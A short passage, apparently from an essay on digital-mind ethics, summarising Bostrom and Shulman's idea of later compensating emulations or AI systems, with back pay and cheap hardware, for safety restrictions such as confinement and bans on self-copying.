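Humans could make early restrictions easier to forgive by compensating emulations for them later. Bostrom and Shulman suggest compensating AI systems for restrictions that public safety required, once better law enforcement has made those restrictions unnecessary. They also suggest keeping saved copies of the systems so that they can receive what they are owed. For example, if an emulation had spent her first year on a guarded computer with no right to copy herself, humans could restart her decades later, with back pay and hardware that cost almost nothing to run.
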